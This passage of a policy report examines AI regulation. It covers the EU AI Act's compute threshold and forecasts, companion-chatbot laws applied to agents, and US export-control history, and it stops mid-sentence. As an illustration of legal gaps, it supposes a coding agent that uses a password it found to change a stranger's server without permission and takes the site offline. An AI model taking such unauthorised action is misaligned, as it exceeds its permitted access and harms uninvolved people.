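A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will (Article 52, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A company planning a large enough training run will often know before the run begins that it will meet the condition. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let the provider support this argument with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission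 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three ways a smaller model might pose such risk: it may reach many people, be easy to run at scale, or become much more capable through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

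Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before designating a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* gives these criteria as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission could still use benchmark results or user numbers to assess a model that relies on distillation or extra inference compute.

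Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duty, unless they pose systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler, providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

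Providers may use a code of practice to show that they comply. A harmonised standard (a type of technical specification under EU law) would offer more legal protection, because a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply. As of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure. Under guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, took 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train. That is 17 times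 the lower threshold but well below the upper one. Because Alibaba released the model under an open-source licence, it has to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials will usually assume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later training always counts as further development of the same model.

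A company that modifies a model may not know how much computation the original developer used. In that case, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Situation | Compute line | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can generate text, audio, images or video | 10^23 | Generally counts as general-purpose |
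| Any general-purpose model | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk |
| Modification of a model whose training compute is known | One third of that compute | Modifier generally becomes a provider |
| Modification where the compute is unknown and the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | Modifier generally becomes a provider |
| Modification where the compute is unknown and the original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Modifier generally becomes a provider |

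The one-third rule would clearly cover Cursor. The company says its own training accounts for 85 per cent of the computation in Composer 2.5, which is

0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7

times as much as went into the open-weight base model. But the rule would miss a modification like the one that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. A third of V3's training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, and all of R1's further training took roughly 1.7 × 10^23. If an outside company had done the same work on V3, it would have built one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 without reaching half of the one-third line, or even a sixth of it. The Commission could still have found a significant change, because the fraction is only indicative, but someone would have had to bring the case to its attention.

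The substitute lines can also produce odd results, because a modifier's legal position can depend on how much another company has disclosed. The Thomson models for professional work were built on Alibaba's Qwen with another 4.6 × 10^23 operations. If Qwen took about 3.7 × 10^24, the addition is 12 per cent of the original and Thomson's developers are not new providers. If they could not be expected to know or estimate Qwen's figure, the line drops to 3.3 × 10^22, and the same work is fourteen times that amount.

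### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, two of which were also above 10^26. The forecast by Kumar and Manning is the best guide for later dates.

They start from the total computation available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume developers spend 40 per cent of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They then divide this training computation among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much computation in total, so models within a factor of ten of the largest got around 90 per cent. The researchers fill each size bracket with simulated models until its computation runs out, and repeat the procedure a thousand times.

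The table gives median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The middle columns are running totals at the end of each year, while the last column counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
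| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column is the useful comparison, because the Act is supposed to single out the most advanced models. By subtraction, roughly 32 models cross the European line in 2026, and about 15 are within a factor of ten of the largest. In 2028 the figures are 48 and 15. On these numbers, about half of the models newly covered in 2026 use less than a tenth of the largest model's compute, and by 2028 about two thirds do. Some may be excellent, since R1 was also small by this measure, but most will probably be ordinary products that would have been impressive a few years earlier.

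A threshold tied to the largest existing model would keep the caseload steady. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator notes the largest model at the start of each quarter, and the rules cover every model trained that quarter that comes within a factor of ten of it. A developer would have to track the size of its rivals' training runs to know its own duties, and many of those figures are secret.

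When the researchers tested the forecast on past data, every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within its 90 per cent range. The forecast tends to undercount because it relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones. But it also uses outsiders' estimates of training compute, and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that these can be too high. Developers may also be putting more of their computation into experiments and less into the final run than the forecast assumes.

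The totals are also not direct counts of the models and providers the Act covers. They include models sold only outside Europe, and perhaps image and video generators that the Act doesn't treat as general-purpose. They leave out companies that become providers by modifying a model. A database may also list several versions built from one pretraining run separately, although the guidelines treat them as a single model if the same provider made them.

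Europe's lower threshold has an advantage over California's because many of the 2026 Claude models that fall below SB 53's line could still be above 10^25. Nesov guesses that Opus 4 used seven times that much training compute. So far, the European threshold's bigger problem has been covering models that are no longer advanced, rather than missing leading ones, though it did miss R1.

### Legislators reopened the Act and left the number alone

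The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, is the EU's first amendment to the AI Act. It mainly responds to late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and compliance costs. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems, the last of which now apply from August 2028, and bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

One of its amendments narrows the definition of a "safety component" in the part of the Act that deals with products, because the original definition risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Legislators made no similar correction to the systemic-risk line. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes in Article 51, which still contains the figure of 10^25 and the Commission's power to amend it.

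The 10^25 threshold received some technical attention. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on the capabilities, categories and risks of general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. Public argument in the autumn was mostly about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

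In November, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute use.

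### Designation and rebuttal in practice

Under the Act, a provider can argue that a harmless model above the threshold does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can add a dangerous model below it. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of either happening. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission does not appear to have done so. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption. In September the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

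Part of the explanation is that the system is new. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the unit responsible had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the median forecast is right, the unit had about one person for every two models above the line. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

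The scientists who can propose a designation took office only in June. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, by late November they had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, and were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control. The account mentions no alert about a model below the line.

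Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. The information requests support his claim for large, well-known providers. They don't show whether designation works, because OpenAI could be identified without a special procedure.

Rebuttal should become more useful as the line ages. A new model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would have been among the leaders in 2023, but its provider could now show with ordinary benchmarks that it is far behind. The provider may not want to, because it would have to prepare the evidence, wait for a decision and contradict its own marketing by telling a regulator that the model is not very good. A large company that already has a compliance team for its best model may find it easier to have that team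 cover the weaker ones too. Few exemptions would therefore be poor evidence that the line is in the right place. Rebuttal could still spare a small company with one model just above 10^25 a good deal of work.

Designating a model below the line is harder, because the Commission must first learn that the model deserves attention. The developer will not notify the Commission, since it has no reason to think it must. Benchmark results are often public, but testing whether a model can help with weapons or hacking is expensive. User numbers are easier to obtain when people use a model through its developer's own service. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without registering, so the 10,000-business test may be of little use for the models that spread most widely.

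Timing makes this worse. R1 came close to the frontier in January 2025 with about a third of the threshold's compute, which made it a plausible candidate for designation. But the relevant chapter of the Act was not yet in force, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers, nineteen months after R1's release, newer models had far surpassed it. Designating R1 for its capabilities would then have been hard to justify, because the Act's standard is a comparison with the most advanced models, even though R1 was as capable as when DeepSeek released it.

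## Laws written for chatbots, applied to agents

Legislators can use a type of product, as well as a number, as a proxy for a harm they want to prevent. They describe the kind of product that causes the harm and apply the law to whatever fits the description. For AI, they have usually described a chatbot, a program that replies to what a person types and whose danger lies in what it writes. Companies now also sell agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent can do damage without writing anything that a person reads, so a law that describes a chatbot may not cover it.

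### The definitions

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, deals with fake accounts. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Under the law, a bot is an automated account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability.

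Later laws deal with chatbots that people treat as friends. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". To be covered, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human (New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)).

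The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose. The chatbot must give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Operators must have a suicide-prevention protocol and disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

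Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bot disclosure law, California | Automated accounts that deceive people to make a sale or influence a vote | Since July 2019 |
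| AI companion law, New York | Systems designed to simulate a human relationship | Since November 2025 |
| SB 243, California | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Since January 2026 |
| Article 50, European Union | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Since August 2026; marking by systems already on the market since 2 December 2026 |
| SB 1119, California | The same chatbots as SB 243, with stricter rules for children | From January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 |
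| S. 9051-B, New York | Nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation | From January 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed companion bot laws by September, all covering systems that hold ongoing conversations. Five of the twelve cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not it forms a relationship with anyone.

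### What the definitions take for granted

The companion laws were written for systems with one human user, to whom the operator owes its duties. An agent that disputes a bill on its user's behalf also affects the employee handling the dispute, who never signed up to use the agent. Article 50 handles this better because it protects anyone who interacts with the system.

The laws are also written for conversations. An agent may receive one instruction and then work for hours while its user is asleep. If New York's law applied, it would be unclear whether this work counted as a continuing interaction, and the user would not be awake to see the reminder required every three hours. Article 50's marking duty is written for output that people read, watch or hear, but an agent's output may be a payment or a deleted file.

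Each law also puts its duties on an identifiable person or company, such as the operator of a chatbot. But an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's tools, and pass part of the work to agents that other people run. Several of the exemptions are written for systems with a fixed purpose, such as customer service or technical assistance, whereas a general agent's purpose is set by its user and can change from day to day.

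The laws rely on these assumptions to different degrees. California's 2018 bot law counts actions as well as posts, which was forward-looking for its time, and the state's definition of a companion chatbot depends more on capability than purpose. But all the laws in the table mainly cover how a machine presents itself to people or what it says to them.

Requiring an AI to identify itself does not always address the harm it can do as an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting prices. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A notice that the shopkeeper was an AI would not have prevented any of this.

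Commercial use of agents has moved beyond experiments. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey of companies, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39 per cent said it had begun experimenting with them. Companies use the word "agent" loosely, so these figures may include some ordinary chatbots. The survey is also a year old, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents in 2026 as widely used for writing software, running business tasks and handling personal errands.

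### An agent that changes a stranger's server

Suppose an amateur programmer tells a coding agent to repair a program that keeps crashing. The agent works for five hours and hands some of the job to other agents. It traces the crash to a stranger's server, finds a password for the server in an old file, and changes a setting without ever sending the stranger a message. The program now works, but the stranger's website goes offline.

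SB 243 exempts a bot used only for technical assistance. If this agent lost the exemption because people also chatted with it, its operator would need a suicide protocol and might have to give the programmer a notice. The stranger could not sue under the act, because the operator may have followed every rule in it. New York's first companion law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" technical help, and an agent that asks no unprompted questions about feelings would fall outside the law's definition anyway.

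New York's second companion law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), probably covers the agent. It applies to generative AI with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and it exempts technical assistants only if they cannot respond on other topics. Most coding agents run on general models that will discuss almost anything. The operator would therefore have to establish that the programmer was an adult before the agent could flatter them, although nothing in the law concerns the server.

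California's bot law does not apply, because nobody was trying to sell anything or win a vote, but it comes closer than one might expect. The agent's actions count, and dealing with a company's system might count as interacting with a person, because § 17940 defines a person to include a corporation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, are the best guide to Article 50. They are not binding, but they discuss agents directly. An agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it needs authorisation. Coding assistants available only to professional developers are exempt because it is obvious to those users that they are dealing with AI, which implies that amateur programmers should get a notice.

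The stranger gets no disclosure. The guidelines exclude calls between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. They also exclude source code, web requests and browser actions from the marking duty, although the agent's written report to the programmer would probably need a mark. If the agent had emailed the stranger to ask permission, it would have had to disclose that it was an AI and say who it was acting for. It avoided this duty by changing the server without contacting the stranger.

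| Rule | Duty towards the programmer | Duty towards the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Bot disclosure law, California | None | None |
| AI companion law, New York | None | None |
| SB 243, California | None if people use the agent only for technical help | None |
| S. 9051-B, New York | Age check before offering certain features | None |
| Article 50, European Union | Notice that the agent is AI; a mark on its written report | None unless the agent contacts a person |

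Legislators wrote Article 50 to prevent deception, and nobody deceived the stranger, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the article. The AI Act's other rules for systems don't clearly cover the case either. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its field of use, not its architecture, and repairing an amateur's program is not one of the listed fields.

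In this example, the duties attached to the ageing 10^25 compute threshold are more useful than the newer rule about conversation. If the agent runs on a model above the threshold, the model's provider must reduce systemic risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control, though one website going offline may be too small to count as a reportable incident. The threshold may not help at all if the agent runs on a good model below it, such as R1.

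### Assistants and game characters as companions

The same definitions can also cover too much. A general assistant that remembers its users can help with a spreadsheet and later discuss a divorce, which makes it capable of meeting social needs. *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether SB 243 covers it, apart from the listed exemptions. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) also expect the California definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

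This may be what legislators should want. Teenagers confide in general assistants as well as in products sold as companions, and a suicide protocol is equally useful in both. But rules suited to a companion can cause problems when they apply to a tool. California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, keeps the definition from SB 243 but replaces its rules for minors. From July 2027, operators that allow child users must turn off persistent conversational memory for them by default. This could protect a child from becoming attached to a chatbot, but it could also make an agent forget a school project halfway through.

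New York's S. 9051-B goes further, listing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they have not established. One is using information about a user's health acquired in an earlier session. Suppose a 16-year-old tells an assistant about a nut allergy on Monday and asks it to order lunch on Tuesday. On a plain reading, the operator breaks the law if the assistant uses that information to avoid nuts. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can write regulations, which might address cases like this.

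Game characters have a similar problem. SB 243 exempts a video game bot only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A scripted innkeeper qualifies. One that runs on a language model may console a player about a death in the family and remember it the next day. It would then lose the exemption and arguably meet the definition of a companion. Covering such a character is defensible, because a lonely player may well confide in it.

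S. 9051-B is harder to defend on this point because it has no exemption for games. It also lists as an unsafe feature any output suggesting that the system is a fictional character who is human or alive. An AI innkeeper in a fantasy game produces such output whenever it talks about its inn. By contrast, the European Commission's guidelines treat AI characters in single-player games as exempt from the notice duty if their nature is obvious to all players.

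New York's two laws show a legislature overcorrecting. The first covered only chatbots with three specific features, so a developer could escape it by removing any one of them, for instance by making the chatbot never ask about feelings unprompted. The second closed that gap with a much broader definition that covers almost any system that converses. New York enacted it in October 2026, less than a year after the first took effect, so slow revision was not the problem.

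### How the AI Act fits agents

Agents pose a different problem for the parts of the AI Act that do not depend on conversation. The Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include most agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that it assumes a product with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks, and human actors with distinct roles, and that agents strain all three assumptions. Their article builds on *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report that Oueslati wrote with Robin Staes-Polet for The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit.

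The Act's high-risk rules depend on intended use, so a provider could try to avoid them by describing its agent as a general assistant. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 make this harder by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

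Classifying systems by field should also help this part of the law outlast many changes in design, an advantage that critics can underrate. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk whether it runs on a large or small model, and whether it chats or works silently. The approach works less well when one agent moves quickly between fields.

Even when an agent counts as high-risk, the Act's duties may not suit it. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which presupposes a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single decision is plainly correct. The Act also requires a stop button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state, but stopping an agent after it has sent a payment may leave things worse than letting it finish. Companies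 that deploy these systems must appoint competent overseers, but as Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, they do not have to implement the provider's oversight measures.

The Act assigns even less responsibility for an agent's tools. Much of what an agent can do depends on these tools, but their makers are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies on contracts to get information from them. Gardhouse and colleagues call this part of a "many-hands problem", in which nobody involved sees the whole risk.

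The code of practice for models with systemic risk calls for tests that give a model tools and let it pursue a goal over many steps, and it lists collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk. These are sensible responses to agents, and the drafters could include them because a code of practice has room for more detail than a statute. However, the code applies to the model's provider, who can't foresee every combination of tools, passwords and permissions that customers will give the model.

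### Does older law already cover agents?

Perhaps none of this matters much, because general law already governs what agents do. Laws on hacking, contracts and negligence cover conduct and its results rather than particular products. If an agent damages a server, the argument runs, a court can decide who caused the damage and whether they took care without defining a chatbot or counting training operations. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves suggest looking to contract law, tort law (which covers negligence and other civil wrongs) and financial regulation.

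Contract law has worked well for agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most American states have adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if no human reviews what they do. Its drafters had much simpler software in mind, but the rule works equally well for an agent that orders live fish. The rule does not help the stranger in the server example, who has no contract with the programmer or the agent's provider.

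Criminal law on computer misuse fits less well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. The programmer asked only for a repair and may not have known the server existed. The agent used a password without authorisation, but a court cannot convict software. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case against someone who told the agent to break in, or who learned what it was doing and let it continue.

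Negligence fits the example best. The stranger could argue that a careful programmer would not have left an old password where the agent could find it, or that a careful company would not sell an agent that uses such passwords without asking. The standard of reasonable care also becomes stricter as good practice improves, even if no one amends a statute. In 2025, California barred defendants from using the defence that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously.

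The stranger would still have to find the programmer, and a server log might show only that someone used a valid password from a rented machine. The stranger would then have to prove whose carelessness caused an outage that also involved a model provider, an agent company and several other agents. Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. A small website may spend more on the claim than it could recover.

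General law does apply to agents, and it is much less likely to go out of date than a definition of a chatbot. But it mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and it depends on knowing who was responsible. Neither lawsuits nor prosecutions would require a company to test an agent before selling it or to report a near miss. Disclosure rules could help with identification if they also covered silent actions. The Commission's guidelines suggest that Europe's digital identity wallets could hold credentials that verify an agent's identity and what its user has authorised it to do. They currently recommend this for disclosure to people, but the stranger in the example would need the same information in the server's log.

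### The first rules written for agents

Governments have begun to publish guidance written for agents. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, partly by restricting its tools and access, and to keep humans meaningfully accountable for what it does. It also covers technical controls and the responsibilities of users.

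The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked in January for evidence on how to secure agents. In February it announced an initiative on agent standards that includes work on security and identity. Neither step imposes legal duties on developers.

Permissions are a better basis for rules than conversation. An agent can change a server only if it can reach the server and log in, regardless of its model's size or whether it talks to anyone. In the example, a technical barrier that confined the agent to the programmer's computer would have protected the stranger. A written list of permitted tools might not have, because the agent found the password by itself.

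The new guidance still assumes that an organisation deploys an agent, sets its permissions and has a person approve the important steps. Human approval works when an agent takes ten important steps a day, but it becomes a formality at ten thousand, or when agents set up other agents faster than anyone can follow. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar doubt about emergency shutdowns, which require someone to specify in advance what should trigger them.

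The word "agent" may also become too broad. If most software comes to plan and act by itself, a rule for agents will cover most software, much as New York's definition of a companion now covers nearly every assistant. Officials in Singapore and Washington can still correct their definition by issuing a new version. Correcting it will be harder once a legislature copies it into a statute.

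## Export controls on computers and chips: thresholds revised for decades

American export officials have been revising technical thresholds since the early 1990s, so their records go back much further than any AI law. For most of that time the thresholds applied to whole computers. The United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed because a foreign weapons laboratory could use them to refine a nuclear design or to replace some test explosions with simulations. Since October 2022 it has also restricted exports of the chips used to train AI models.

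### A speed score for computers

The score was called composite theoretical performance, and its unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. It measures speed, whereas training compute is a total. Exporters calculated it from a machine's specifications. They took each processor's rate of operations and multiplied it by a weight for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it worked on:

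weight = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

The score counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. Exporters then added up the results for all the processors, counting each one after the first at three quarters or less. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, a higher score meant more raw speed in principle but did not show how well a machine would run a given program.

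In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS. A panel report in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Close allies needed no licence, while "Tier 3" covered about 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table shows the civilian limit for Tier 3 by date of announcement. It draws mainly on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress.

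| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

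### The 1998 act and the Power Mac G4

Congress made the thresholds harder to change in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. It had grounds for concern because exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory after the 1996 relaxation.

The act created a separate, lower threshold. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, the research group that first proposed the measure, reproduces the original text in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Anyone exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only by sending Congress a report on whether comparable computers were available abroad, all their potential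 military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new figure took effect 180 days after the report. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious.

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, 21 months later, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie lists the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. Steve Jobs announced that the government classed the computer as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Apple then advertised it as a "Personal Supercomputer", with a television commercial in which tanks surrounded the machine.

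Jobs exaggerated the export restrictions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the rule in force at the launch, required Apple to get a licence to sell the G4 to a military buyer in Tier 3. For a civilian buyer there, Apple only had to give notice and wait ten days, unless an agency objected.

The act's waiting period delayed only part of the same rule. Clinton could raise the civilian licence limit without waiting, and the increase from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS took effect on 3 August. He had reported to Congress on 26 July that the notice level would rise to 6,500, because officials had concluded that computers up to that speed were too widely available to control. But under the act, that increase could not take effect until 23 January 2000, so for almost five months exporters had to file notices about a desktop computer that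 was below the new level.

Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, not counting the break after a session of Congress ends, according to the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. Clinton had reported in August 2000 that the notice level would rise to 28,000 MTOPS, but under the old rule the increase could not take effect until February 2001. By then he had sent another report under the shorter rule. *High Performance Computer Export*, a notice to exporters, gives 20 March as the date for the next level, so the 28,000 level lasted a few weeks after a six-month wait.

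### What the studies and auditors found

The 1996 limits were based largely on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart carried out for the Commerce and Defense departments. They judged which computers the government could realistically control by looking at each machine's speed, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the maker had sold, and whether the maker sold them directly or through dealers. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those up to 7,000 would be by 1997.

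Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* tests three premises behind any such limit: that some military work needs fast computers, that some hostile country is able to do that work, and that the computers have features that make control possible. A threshold therefore has a lower and an upper bound. Machines below the lower bound are too common to control, and a threshold above the upper bound leaves a rival with all the speed it needs. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no threshold will work.

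GAO criticised the 1995 study for offering no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and for not assessing what countries of concern could do with them. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the data. GAO's 1998 analysis suggested that foreign suppliers were not selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries without restrictions. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

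Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the approach had failed. It found that people were linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, although a single machine above 28,000 MTOPS needed a licence. It included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Government experts and manufacturers told the auditors that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure.

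GAO nevertheless objected each time the president raised the limit. In 2001 the White House justified raising it to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked the ten companies and found that only one made such a server. Defense officials told the auditors that they had chosen the figure based on the market and what they thought they could control. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

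These criticisms are compatible. A low limit can fail to stop anyone who can build a cluster, while raising it still lets buyers get machines that are easier to use and more reliable. GAO complained that officials focused on which computers were common and rarely considered which were dangerous.

### A new metric in 2006

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS. The change came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS rated cheap systems built from ordinary processors as equal to specialised supercomputers that mattered far more to national security. Cheap processors had gained sound and video circuits that performed many short operations at once, and counting those operations could overstate a machine's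 value for scientific work up to twofold.

The new score, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplied the rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. A vector machine therefore needed a licence above

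0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second,

and any other machine above

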